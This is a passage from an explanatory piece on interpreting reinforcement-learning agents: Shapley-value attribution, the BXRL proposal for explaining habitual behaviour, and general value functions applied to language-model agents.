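Suppose a robot takes the dry road exactly when there is ice and the parcel is fragile, and each condition holds half the time, independently of the other. The probability that it takes the dry road is 0.25 with neither input known, 0.5 with either one known to be true, and 1 with both known to be true. Averaged over the two orders in which the inputs can be revealed, ice and fragility each contribute 0.375, which adds up to the full rise of 0.75. The prediction version could explain a GVF that predicts falls by replacing predicted return with predicted falls.

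The behaviour version can credit an input that the robot ignores. If the temperature reading is below zero exactly when the ice sensor detects ice, knowing the temperature is enough to predict the robot's choice. The method then credits both readings equally, even if the policy uses only the ice sensor. This happens because the method fills in unknown inputs by averaging over the matching states that the policy visits.

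An exact calculation has to cover every subset of inputs, and 20 inputs have more than a million subsets. Beechey and Şimşek instead train one network to estimate the agent's behaviour from partial inputs and another to estimate the Shapley values for every state. They prove that sufficiently flexible networks would give exact answers if training found the best possible solution. In practice, the estimated contributions may not add up to the correct total, so a final step divides the difference equally among the inputs. This corrects the total, but the individual contributions may still be wrong.

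### How training produced the behaviour

GVFs also don't explain why a robot brakes on ice. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often need an explanation for a habit rather than a single action. Its example is a music service that plays *The Final Countdown* in response to 10% of requests. Each choice may be defensible, and only the pattern needs explaining. The paper pooled three surveys, which included 192 papers on explaining whole policies and 105 on explaining single actions. None of the methods let users specify a behaviour and ask why it occurs.

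Their solution starts with a behaviour measure, a function that assigns a number to a policy. For the delivery robot, it could be the average probability of braking over a fixed collection of icy scenes. The exploring robot would score 0.05, and the one whose software update made it always brake would score 1. A GVF for a fixed state and action also assigns a number to a policy, but Rachum and colleagues' measures use only the policy's action probabilities, so computing them requires no simulation or knowledge of what happens next.

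This makes it easy to calculate how the measure responds to small changes in the policy's parameters. Data attribution, an existing method, could then trace a habit to training data. If one stored step of experience led training to raise a parameter by 0.01, and the measure rises by 2 for each unit of that parameter, the step added about 0.02 to the measure. Ranking the steps by this estimate would show which experiences contributed most to the robot's braking. Another existing method could search for the smallest change to the policy that would bring the measure down to a target.

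Rachum and colleagues propose these adaptations but did not implement any of them, so there is no evidence yet on how well the resulting explanations work. They provide a driving simulator in which others can try them. A braking measure also contains no information about falls, so engineers who wanted to know where the habit came from and what it would lead to would need both the measure and a GVF.

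### How large the tested agents are

Nearly all the evidence that GVFs can explain an agent's decisions comes from games and small simulations, such as Lunar Lander, Tug of War and the simulated taxi. The experiments on real robots and a prosthetic arm show that learning thousands of predictions is practical, but most did not test explanations of a policy. The machine-failure predictions of Yan and colleagues do not involve an agent.

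Researchers have started to use similar predictions in language-model agents, though for other purposes. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) tests agents in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, simulated environments where an agent does household tasks or science experiments by typing commands. One model predicts what the agent would observe next after each action it is considering, and another estimates the value of the resulting state. A person could read the predicted observation, but the value estimate still reduces everything after it to a single number.

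*Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) replaces the number with text. A language model writes several descriptions of what might follow an action, then summarises them in a written evaluation that helps train the agent. Unlike a GVF, the descriptions can mention outcomes that nobody listed in advance. But a sentence such as "this will probably annoy the customer" is too imprecise for its error to be measured exactly.

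*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) is closest to the mathematics of GVFs. It estimates how strongly a language-model agent can steer what happens by sampling states from the agent's future. It chooses how far ahead to sample at random, with the probability of each later step falling at the same rate as the discount. The average of any feature over such samples, divided by 1 − γ, is that feature's GVF. Engineers could therefore draw separate samples after each of two possible actions and compare the deleted files or money spent, without training a new network.
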